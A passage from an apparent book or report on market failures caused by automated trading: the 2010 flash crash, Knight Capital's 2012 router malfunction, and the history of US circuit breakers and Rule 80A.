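The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini traded, had an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic, meant to interrupt chains of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and that sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next stop order. If the exchange's system calculated that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The system then set a new price by auction, as it did at the start of each day.

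The E-mini fell to its low for the day, 1,056, just before the pause. When trading resumed, buy orders increased, selling pressure eased, and the price began to rise. The program then sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, as the market rose. This suggests the market could absorb the sale once buyers had a moment to respond, though not at the speed and in the conditions of the previous few minutes.

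Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so programs probably sent most of the new buy orders. Prices might have recovered without the pause, since futures had become very cheap, but the timing makes the pause the most likely reason they turned when they did. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, noted that the safeguard had also been triggered several times in the E-mini during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

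### From futures to individual shares

Arbitrage spread the first part of the fall from futures to stocks, as it had in 1987. Firms bought E-mini contracts and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the S&P 500 stocks and trades all day like a share. From 2:41 to 2:44, SPY fell about 3%, in step with the futures.

The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures had begun to recover. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC staffs found that about 86% of securities fell less than 10% from their 2:40 price. The other 14% fell further, some to one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. About 70% of the US-listed securities affected were ETFs.

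The one-cent prices came from stub quotes. Market makers who had to quote both a buying and a selling price could do so by offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000, prices at which nobody expected to trade. Suppose an investor holds 500 shares worth $40 each and has placed a stop order to sell them all at $36. When the price falls to $36, the order becomes an instruction to sell at whatever price is available. If the only remaining buyers want 200 shares at $30 and 100 at $20, the last 200 shares sell at the stub quote of one cent. The investor receives $8,002 for shares that were worth $20,000 a few minutes earlier.

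Small investors' orders made this worse. Brokers usually send such orders to dealers who fill many of them from their own holdings, but during the crash many of these dealers passed most or all of the orders on to the exchanges, where buyers were already scarce. Short sales, in which the seller borrows the shares, made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. Hardly anyone would deliberately sell short at a penny, so many of these sellers probably used orders with no price limit.

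Differences between exchanges may also have contributed to the crash. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, while other markets kept trading it at full speed. Some market participants thought this drove orders to markets with fewer buyers. Others thought the delay brought in buyers who would otherwise have missed the chance to trade. The preliminary report did not settle the question.

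### Why many programs stopped together

Many of the buyers were missing because firms had built pauses into their trading systems. If a price moved too far too quickly, or the firm reached a limit on its losses or holdings, the system stopped trading until somebody reviewed the situation. After futures prices fell, many of the programs that normally offered to buy and sell shares reached such limits at about the same time.

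Each firm had good reasons for these limits. A sudden 10% fall in a large company's shares may be a data error, and a program that trades on bad data can lose a great deal before anyone notices. According to the regulators' interviews with firms, traders and risk managers then checked whether the prices were real, how much the firm had made or lost, and whether its computers could handle the volume. Because so many different securities were falling together, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

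They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades. Suppose a stock falls from $40 to $15 within a few minutes, and a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them at $35 as the market recovers. It appears to have made $20,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own and must buy them at $40, so it loses $5,000. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades only after the market had closed, so at 2:46 no firm could know which purchases would stand.

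For example, ten market makers might each offer to buy 1,000 shares close to the current price, with their programs set to stop after a fall of 5%. If a fault stops one program, an order to sell 2,000 shares still gets a fair price from the other nine firms. If the price falls 5%, all ten programs stop, and the same order goes to the stub quotes. Setting the limits at different levels doesn't necessarily help. Once the first firm stops, fewer buyers remain, so the next sale pushes the price down further and may trigger the second firm's limit, then the third's.

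The exchange's pause stopped all trading in the E-mini at once and let orders accumulate. When individual market makers paused their own trading, they withdrew their offers to buy while other traders' sell orders kept arriving, which made the shortage of buyers worse.

After the systems stopped, the people in charge chose different responses. Some firms resumed trading with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, or offered to trade fewer shares. A significant number left the market altogether. A few went back to trading by hand, but with volume up almost tenfold, they could follow only some of the stocks they normally traded. For several minutes, the pauses shifted some decisions from the programs back to people. But a firm that had automated trading in thousands of stocks no longer had enough traders to take over.

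### What the account records show

The best evidence on the futures market comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the time to the nearest second, the accounts on both sides, and which side had accepted the other's waiting order. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

The researchers sorted accounts by behaviour. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days, end each day with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to that position throughout the day. For an account trading 10,000 contracts daily, the last test allowed its minute-by-minute position to differ from its closing position by typically about 50 contracts. The researchers labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders. They classified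 all intermediaries before 6 May, so a firm that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its category.

| Group | How the researchers defined it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 busiest intermediaries | Share of volume fell from 34.2% to 28.6% on 6 May; never held more than about 4,000 contracts |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, about 190 a day | Share fell from 10.5% to 9.0%; never held more than 1,500 |
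| Fundamental Sellers | Finished the day short by at least 15% of their own volume | Sold about 34,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought during the fall |
| Fundamental Buyers | Finished the day long by at least 15% of their own volume | Bought too little to match the sellers |
| Opportunistic Traders | Accounts that fitted no other group | Bought most of the difference, probably hedging by selling shares |
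| Small Traders | Traded fewer than ten contracts in a day | Made up less than 1% of volume |

The two groups of intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while the sell program alone was for 75,000. They could hold contracts until a later buyer arrived, but could not replace that buyer. On 6 May, the fast firms kept to their usual limits on holdings, to protect their own money. They bought in the early minutes, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and the price fell further as they sold.

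The researchers then compared each group's purchases and sales in each second with the change in price in that second and the previous 20. On ordinary days the High Frequency Traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, while the Market Makers did the opposite. During the fall on 6 May, the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change significantly but the Market Makers' did. Some Market Maker accounts did not trade that day.

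High Frequency Traders also tended to take the last orders at a price just before it changed. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of aggressive sales (those that accept a waiting offer to buy) at the best buying price. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. A firm that does this uses up the remaining offers to buy slightly before other sellers do. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

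These results are strong evidence that the fast firms' programs did not malfunction or switch to some special crash behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the firms were harmless, because trading that has little effect in a deep market can do damage when buyers are scarce. The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The 2011 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The 2014 version said they contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published article makes neither claim and reports only that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell.

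The data also leave out unfilled orders, so they can't show a firm withdrawing its offers to buy. They cover only futures, while the simultaneous pauses did most of their damage in shares. The study doesn't independently confirm the official account, because that account drew on an early version of it.

### Disputes over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it argued that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had risen while the firm was selling. CME defended the seller in its October 2010 reply to the official report. It pointed out that the order made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while it was being filled, and that the program had sold more than half of the contracts as the market rallied.

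The point about the rally is accurate, since the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, but this doesn't show that the first 35,000 did no harm. CME also had an interest in defending a customer and its own market. Its percentages compare the order with total volume, which includes contracts that fast firms traded with each other. A better comparison is with other investors who wanted to change their holdings. During the 13 minutes of the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold just over 80,000 contracts net and Fundamental Buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts made up over two-fifths of that selling and slightly exceeded the difference between the sales and the purchases. Other sellers sold the rest, so it is fair to call the program the largest single contributor, but it wasn't the whole cause.

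The market data firm Nanex raised a different objection, arguing that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so other traders must have pushed the price down. But Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's own trading in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

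Menkveld and Yueshen's larger argument is about fragmentation, the division of trading among many markets. They argue that the arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery, as the Brady task force thought it had in 1987. This is consistent with the finding that arbitrage carried the fall into shares, because the link could have worked for several minutes and then failed. The economist Ananth Madhavan found that ETFs whose prices fell to stub-quote levels had their trading split among more markets.

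In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel. Other traders who see large offers to sell may expect the price to fall and lower their own bids. The spoofer can sell before the fall and buy back more cheaply afterwards. Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled.

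According to the CFTC, his program ran for more than two hours on 6 May, and its orders made up between a fifth and almost a third of the sell orders visible in the E-mini. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

The case against Sarao exposed a weakness in the first official account, the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC staffs, which did not mention him. The report noted that there were far more sell orders than buy orders between 2:30 and 2:45. Some of the earlier sell orders were probably Sarao's. This could not be seen in trade records, because his fake orders were meant never to trade. However, he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar tactics on many other days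 without a crash. He may well have unsettled an already nervous market, but his guilty plea to spoofing does not show that the crash would have been avoided without him.

### What firms and investors did afterwards

Exchanges responded quickly, pausing trading in individual shares from June 2010 and later replacing those pauses with price bands. They also adopted clearer rules on which trades they would cancel, which removed one of the reasons firms had given for staying out of the market. From December they banned stub quotes, requiring market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the current price. Regulators wanted some of these changes to keep programs quoting, because they had seen the damage when programs stopped.

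There is less evidence about changes inside firms. Portfolio insurance lost clients within months of the 1987 crash, but nothing comparable happened to programs that sell a percentage of volume. Vahey and Oppenheimer still used such a program as their simple example after the 2010 crash. A seller could avoid the mistake of 6 May by setting a minimum price or a maximum rate of selling, and still let the program decide the timing and size of every order.

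In slides on their study of the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues cited a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers blamed reliance on computers and high-frequency trading for the day's events. Critics of fast trading have claimed that the crash drove $250 billion out of equity funds.

That figure is roughly investors' net withdrawals from mutual funds holding US shares between the crash and early 2012. The crash is unlikely to explain all of it, because these funds had seen net withdrawals every year since 2007, including about $150 billion in 2008, according to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association. Many savers were moving to bond funds, which took in more than $350 billion in 2009. The European debt crisis, which had unsettled markets on the morning of the crash, gave them another reason to sell shares.

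The flash crash hurt ETF investors far more than investors in ordinary mutual funds, who trade at a price set once a day after the market closes. By then, most of the fall on 6 May had reversed. Yet ETFs took in more than $100 billion in 2010, which suggests that fear of another crash was not the main motive for the withdrawals from mutual funds. The crash may have persuaded some people to leave the stock market, and withdrawals from US equity funds continued almost every week for the rest of that year. But investors probably would have withdrawn most of the $250 billion anyway.

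## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital lost the money on 1 August 2012 because it was unknowingly running code it had stopped using in 2003. The trading programs in the flash crash, by contrast, had mostly worked as their designers intended. The fullest account of Knight's loss is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight's brokerage subsidiary. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight Capital Group's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*) also traced the loss to an installation of new trading software.

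Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, both for customers and for itself. Many of its customers were brokers who served small investors. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) explained that these investors' orders almost never reached an exchange, because brokers sent them to computers run by Knight or its main competitors, Citadel, Citigroup and UBS. By 2012 about a third of trades in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange took place elsewhere, up from about 15% of all trades in 2009.

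The exchange wanted some of these orders back, so it set up a Retail Liquidity Program. The SEC approved the program on 3 July and it opened on 1 August, which left firms four weeks to prepare. Knight saw the program as a threat to its market share but changed its software so that its customers could take part. Fortune (2012) counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules so far that year, and 93 at its rival Nasdaq. Most were minor, but trading firms had to keep altering their systems to comply.

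### How retired code came back into use

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent many of Knight's orders to the market. It received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent out child orders to fill them.

Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. A counter in the code added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test Power Peg afterwards. After that, Power Peg, if activated, would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because no order activated it.

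In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code for the exchange's program, intended to replace Power Peg. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had previously turned on Power Peg. On servers with the new code, "yes" now meant that the order was eligible for the exchange's program, but on servers with the old code it still turned on Power Peg. The change was therefore safe only if every server had the new code.

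SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work and had no written procedure for installing code in SMARS.

Knight had one more chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began e-mailing a group of employees about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent them 97 of these e-mails before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Anyone who had read one and remembered that Power Peg was a retired function would have had a reason to check the new installation.

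Knight could have prevented the loss with little skill or money by deleting the old code or choosing a new flag. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could also have prevented it.

### What happened after the market opened

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, that server bought 500 and kept buying, because it received no signal that the order was complete. Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

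Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. At one point they tried a common repair and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version had been safe only while no order carried the flag, and customers were now sending flagged orders, so Power Peg became active on those seven servers too. If flagged orders were spread evenly among the servers, the share that went wrong rose from one in eight to all. The SEC did not publish the time of this repair, so we can't tell how much of the loss it caused.

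SMARS mishandled 212 parent orders. From these it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each parent order led to almost 19,000 trades on average, of about 100 shares each. A limit on the size of individual orders would not have caught the error, for the same reason that the 5,000-share cap in the Coca-Cola example fails when someone enters the wrong total.

When SMARS stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It had also broken the rules on short selling by labelling the short sales as ordinary ones and not arranging to borrow the shares.

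Knight's orders moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14 (Wagner 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). A firm that buys at prices its own orders have driven up usually has to sell for less once those orders stop. In stocks whose prices its orders affected less, Knight could still build up a large position without triggering the exchanges' price-based pauses.

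Knight had to keep most of the trades. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to the Daily Maverick. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, raised the rules on erroneous trades in a telephone call with the SEC's chairman that afternoon, hoping for some flexibility, but she did not express a view, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). The clearer cancellation rules adopted after the flash crash protected the firms that had traded with Knight and probably made an exception for Knight harder to justify.

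Estimates of the loss vary slightly. Knight first announced $440 million. It later reported a trading loss of $457.6 million in its annual report, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. The SEC put the loss at over $460 million.

### What a working limit would have saved

The mistaken trades went into an internal account called the 33 Account. Among other things, this account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order, and Power Peg was producing such trades. Knight had set a gross limit of $2 million on the account's long and short positions combined, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

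Knight's final long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion, built up over 45 minutes at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in 0.8 seconds. The loss was about 6.9% of the final positions. The table applies the same percentage to smaller positions to estimate how much Knight would have lost if SMARS had been stopped earlier.

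| SMARS stops after | Position | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $100 million |
| 20 minutes | $3.0 billion | $200 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real pace was probably uneven and may well have increased after the staff removed the new code, in which case the account would have taken longer than 0.8 seconds to reach its limit. But even at a tenth of the average pace, it would have taken only eight seconds. The account also held positions from other sources, so a strict $2 million block might sometimes have stopped legitimate trading, and Knight might have wanted a higher limit. A $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost roughly $7 million.

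A person with the authority to disconnect SMARS could also have saved most of the money, though not as much as an automatic block. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. According to Reuters, the exchange's officials took about ten minutes to trace the orders to Knight, and Knight took another ten to find the source inside the firm. If that is right, SMARS kept trading for about 25 minutes after Knight found the source. The SEC found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that the firm had no procedures to guide them in such an incident.

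In 1987, portfolio managers could stop selling by not placing the next order, but in 2012 SMARS was making about 1,500 trades a second without human approval. Stopping it meant shutting down a system that also handled customers' genuine orders, and the staff had incomplete information and no instructions for doing so. Their reluctance is understandable, but each minute of delay cost about $10 million.

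### The controls that Knight had

Knight was not trading without controls. It had several, but none was in a position to stop SMARS from sending too many orders.

| Control | What it did | Why the orders got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Three systems ahead of SMARS looked for mistaken orders | The 212 parent orders were genuine, and the error came later |
| Price cap | Kept orders within 9.5% of the best quoted price at the time SMARS received the parent order | It did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, as these were |
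| Position limits | Set maximum positions for some trading groups | They did not count orders still waiting to trade, and no firm-wide limit blocked new orders |
| Position monitor | Displayed the firm's positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when volume was high |
| Automatic shutdown | Stopped certain strategies in one trading group when they reached a loss limit | It did not cover SMARS |

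Knight knew how to build the kind of automatic shutdown it needed, because it had put one on some of its trading strategies. It had not put one on its router, perhaps because a router seemed less dangerous. A trading strategy determines what to buy and can obviously be wrong, whereas a router only splits up an order that somebody else has already decided on and checked, and selects where to send the pieces.

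SMARS had narrower authority than many of the programs that traded for Knight's own account, because it had no permission to decide how many shares to buy. But only a counter in its own code kept it to the customer's total, so when Knight moved the counter, SMARS could buy any quantity. Limiting a program's scope protects a firm only if something outside the program enforces the limit. The SEC suggested a simple check of this kind, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. With 500 shares coming in and 600 going out, the check would have caught the error on the first customer's order.

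### A firm that thought it was complying

The Market Access Rule had been fully in force for eight months at the time of the loss. Firms had to comply with its first provisions by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November. The rule required Knight to have controls that would block mistaken orders and orders beyond the firm's capital limits, whether they came from a customer or from Knight itself.

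Before the first deadline, Knight's compliance department and its business and technology staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, a method much less likely to find a missing control than a broken one. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the position monitor could not stop orders.

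Later reviews had the same weakness, and staff spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its controls, which had omitted a large proprietary trading group and the lead market making desk. In March 2012 the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. The certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, but Joyce believed he was certifying that the firm complied.

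Knight had also received a costly warning. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend using made-up data. On Monday morning its lead market making desk was still using that data to produce automatic quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. These changes were sensible, but Knight did not ask whether another system might send bad orders for a different reason. The two software errors had little in common, but a firm-wide limit that blocked orders could have reduced both losses.

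In October 2013 the SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule, against Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. The order was probably more useful as guidance for other brokers. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised them to consider whether their controls were adequate, including controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

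Knight is a poor test of whether the rule worked, because the firm broke it. But the case shows that a rule can be in force for a year without restraining a program if the firm decides for itself which controls are adequate and nobody checks. Knight had certified that it was complying, but the rule had not led it to keep its staff more closely involved or delay its new software.

### What happened to Knight afterwards

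The loss equaled about 30% of Knight's shareholders' equity, according to an analyst quoted by Reuters. A brokerage may be less able than a manufacturer to survive such a loss without outside help, because it depends on other firms' willingness to trade with it and lend to it. In its notice of the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) described a loss of confidence among customers and trading partners, and a liquidity crisis that threatened its ability to continue.

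Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade together invested $400 million in Knight on 6 August. They received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million shares at $1.50 each, a 73% stake. Knight's shares were trading at $3.11 that afternoon, even after a further fall. Knight had turned down a $500 million loan from its competitor Citadel, which would also have received a minority stake, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

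Customers returned quickly. The fund manager Vanguard and the broker E*Trade stopped sending orders to Knight but resumed by 6 August. Knight's share of market making in Apple stock fell from 20% to 2% by the Friday after the loss, then returned to 19.4% the following Monday. Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, recovered more slowly. Its volume fell 44% in August, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). Knight reported that volumes in its electronic execution business, which included Knight Match, had largely recovered by the end of September.

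Even so, profits from market making fell from $256 million in 2011 to $127 million in 2012, excluding the August loss and other one-off items. Knight blamed this mainly on lost client business after 1 August and on quieter markets, but did not say how much each contributed. Knight had reason to emphasise its recovery because it was seeking shareholders' approval for a merger, but the Apple figures came from an outside data service and show the same pattern.

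The orders that left Knight in those few days probably went mostly to other firms' programs. Citadel, Citigroup and UBS, the most likely destinations for small investors' orders, also matched them by computer. The New York Stock Exchange temporarily moved Knight's market-making duties in more than 500 stocks to Getco, which Bloomberg News described as an automated trading firm. The Knight employees who worked on those stocks moved with them, so people still did part of the work. But there is no sign that customers moved their orders to firms where human traders made more of the decisions.

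Knight does not appear to have given many decisions back to traders either. It said in its 2012 annual report that automated models still carried out the vast majority of its market making for its own account, and that it planned to invest more in them. It had 1,524 employees at the end of the year, about 100 more than a year earlier, but it attributed the increase to an acquired futures business and to growth in market making and reverse mortgages. WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital* reported new heads of operations, risk and technology, and Knight said that it had strengthened its controls. It may also have required some programs to get approval more often without announcing it.

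Getco agreed in December 2012 to merge with Knight after outbidding Virtu Financial, another electronic market maker, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG*. The merger closed on 1 July 2013 and created KCG Holdings, and Joyce left within days. KCG expected to make only limited changes to its products in the near term. Just before the merger, Knight sold its US institutional bond sales and trading business, part of a division that relied more on salespeople and client relationships than Knight's market making did.

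Meanwhile, its role on the exchange grew. GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) announced that their combined unit would be responsible for about 1,551 securities on the New York Stock Exchange and its sister market, the most of any designated market maker. Its trades would go through Knight Capital Americas, the subsidiary whose router had failed eleven months earlier.

The combined firm lasted four years. In July 2017 Virtu Financial (2017) completed its purchase of KCG for about $1.4 billion in cash, or $20 a share. The purchase gave Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, much of the Knight business it had tried to buy in 2012.

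## How do circuit breakers work, and do they limit what programs may do?

Circuit breakers were in force while Knight's router was sending its unwanted orders, but they respond to price moves, and a firm can ruin itself without moving any price very far. US exchanges have tried four designs since 1987: halts of the whole market, curbs on index arbitrage, pauses in single stocks, and moving price bands. Only the curbs on index arbitrage, which the New York Stock Exchange enforced under its Rule 80A until 2007, restricted a particular kind of trading. The other three apply equally to programs and human traders.

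### Halting the whole market

On 19 October 1987 no actively traded stock index future had a daily price limit, which forbids trades beyond a set distance from the previous day's price. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, the CFTC (1988) reported that three futures exchanges had imposed emergency limits by 23 October. Supporters thought limits kept markets from overreacting, but a limit could also leave many orders unfilled or drive them to another market that was still open.

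In October 1988 the exchanges adopted circuit breakers that halt stocks, options and futures together, which avoids sending orders from a halted market to one that is still open. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, the purpose was to replace unplanned halts with planned ones. In October 1987 trading in many stocks had stopped for lack of buyers, and several options and futures exchanges had closed without coordinating. A halt begins when the market falls far enough from the previous day's close, and the exchanges have changed the thresholds several times.

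| Approved | Index | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points; 400 points | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | 250 points; 400 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points; 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%; 20%; 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%; 13%; 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

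Under the 1988 rules, the first halt on the day of the 1987 crash would have come before 2:00 p.m., probably after the General Motors fund had sold most of its $1.1 billion of stock. A one-hour halt would have given pension managers time to telephone their advisers and buyers time to raise money. The portfolio insurers' models would still have required the same sales at the same prices when trading resumed. Halts conflicted with the continuous trading that portfolio insurance assumed, but many clients had dropped the strategy before the exchanges adopted halts.

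A threshold set in points becomes tighter as the index rises. In 1988, 250 points was 12% of the Dow, but by July 1996 it was 4.5%. The exchanges raised the thresholds in January 1997, though not by enough. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%, by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow took 24 minutes to reach the 550-point threshold, and the second halt closed the market for the day at 3:30 p.m. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%.

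The staff of the President's Working Group concluded that neither halt had been necessary. Brokers were not short of money, most firms had little trouble filling orders, and during the first halt most traders waited for it to end. In 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers for halts to percentages.

These percentages were in force during the flash crash, when the Dow fell about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%. Even a 15% fall would not have halted trading, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the mutual fund's program started selling at 2:32.

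The 2012 rules lowered the first threshold to 7% and moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m., so they would probably have halted the market that afternoon. Futures began to recover after a five-second pause, so a 15-minute halt may have been longer than necessary for them. But it would have covered most of the minutes in which the worst trades in individual shares took place.

### The curbs on index arbitrage

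In January 1988 the New York Stock Exchange asked its members not to use its automated systems for index arbitrage on days when the Dow had moved 75 points, and it soon lowered the threshold to 50. In April the SEC approved a formal version, Rule 80A, for a six-month trial. This version came closest to restricting automation itself, because it kept arbitrage orders out of the electronic order system but let traders take them to the floor by hand.

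In October the exchange added a procedure called the sidecar. If S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, program-trading orders for the stocks in the index went into separate electronic files for five minutes. The system paired purchases with sales and reported any excess to the specialists. The exchange's definition of program trading included baskets that people had chosen, so the sidecar delayed those orders too.

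Share prices plunged again on 13 October 1989, and the exchange proposed a stricter rule in response to public outrage over program trading. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reported that most comment letters to the SEC opposed it, but the SEC approved it in July 1990. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points, the rule allowed an arbitrageur to sell an S&P 500 stock only at a price that did not push it lower.

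Suppose a stock traded at $50.25 and then at $50.00. An arbitrageur selling the stock had to wait for a buyer willing to pay more than $50.00. A pension fund selling it for any other reason could accept $50.00 at once, even if a program sent the order. After a 50-point rise, the same restriction applied in reverse to arbitrageurs' purchases. The rule now also covered arbitrage orders that traders sent by hand, so it restricted the strategy whether or not a computer carried it out.

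The rule substantially restricted index arbitrage. Overdahl and McMillan, whose study the President's Working Group summarised, found that it reduced the volume by as much as two-thirds while in effect. Stock and futures prices remained linked but took longer to adjust to each other. Goldstein and colleagues found that share prices were slightly less volatile under the rule, but an earlier, smaller study by Santoni and Liu found more volatility on days when the Dow moved 50 points. The Working Group's staff thought the evidence too weak to justify keeping the rule as it was.

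As with the market-wide halts, the exchange had kept the threshold at a fixed number of points while the Dow rose. Fifty points was about 2.5% of the index in 1988 and less than 1% ten years later. The rule took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, so a measure meant for unusual days applied, on average, more than once per trading session.

The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) raised the threshold to 2%, which the Dow would have reached 42 times in 1998. It also abolished the sidecar, because firms had sent few program orders while it was in effect. The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that a looser rule would increase arbitrage and volatility and hurt small investors. The SEC replied that it might make little sense to single out a strategy that keeps stock and futures prices in line.

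The exchange repealed what remained of the rule in October 2007, after the rule had taken effect 15 times that year. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the exchange argued that the market was as likely to reverse direction without the rule as with it. It also pointed out that the rule covered none of the many other strategies traders had developed since the 1980s.

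Rule 80A was so narrow that it would have been a poor defence in all three disasters. Index arbitrage was a small part of the exchange's volume on the day of the 1987 crash, and the rule would not have restricted the insurers' direct sales of shares. The rule might even have made the crash worse, since the Brady task force thought conditions were at their worst after arbitrage had broken down.

On 6 May 2010, a 2% threshold would probably have slowed arbitrage on the exchange before the worst of the fall, but arbitrageurs could have sold elsewhere. Knight's router was not doing index arbitrage.

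### From pauses to price bands

After the flash crash, the exchanges added circuit breakers for individual stocks. From June 2010, if the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every exchange for five minutes. The exchanges soon extended these pauses to more stocks and to many exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

This design was weak because a pause could begin only after a trade at the extreme price. The first pause, on 16 June, followed a few mistaken trades in Washington Post Company shares at about twice the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the mistake had already interrupted everyone's trading in the stock.

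Limit Up-Limit Down, which began to replace the pauses in April 2013, blocks the mistaken trade itself. It keeps a pause for cases where the price really is changing, which the Federal Register (2013) calls "more fundamental price moves". The bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which the NYSE defines as the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives these percentages:

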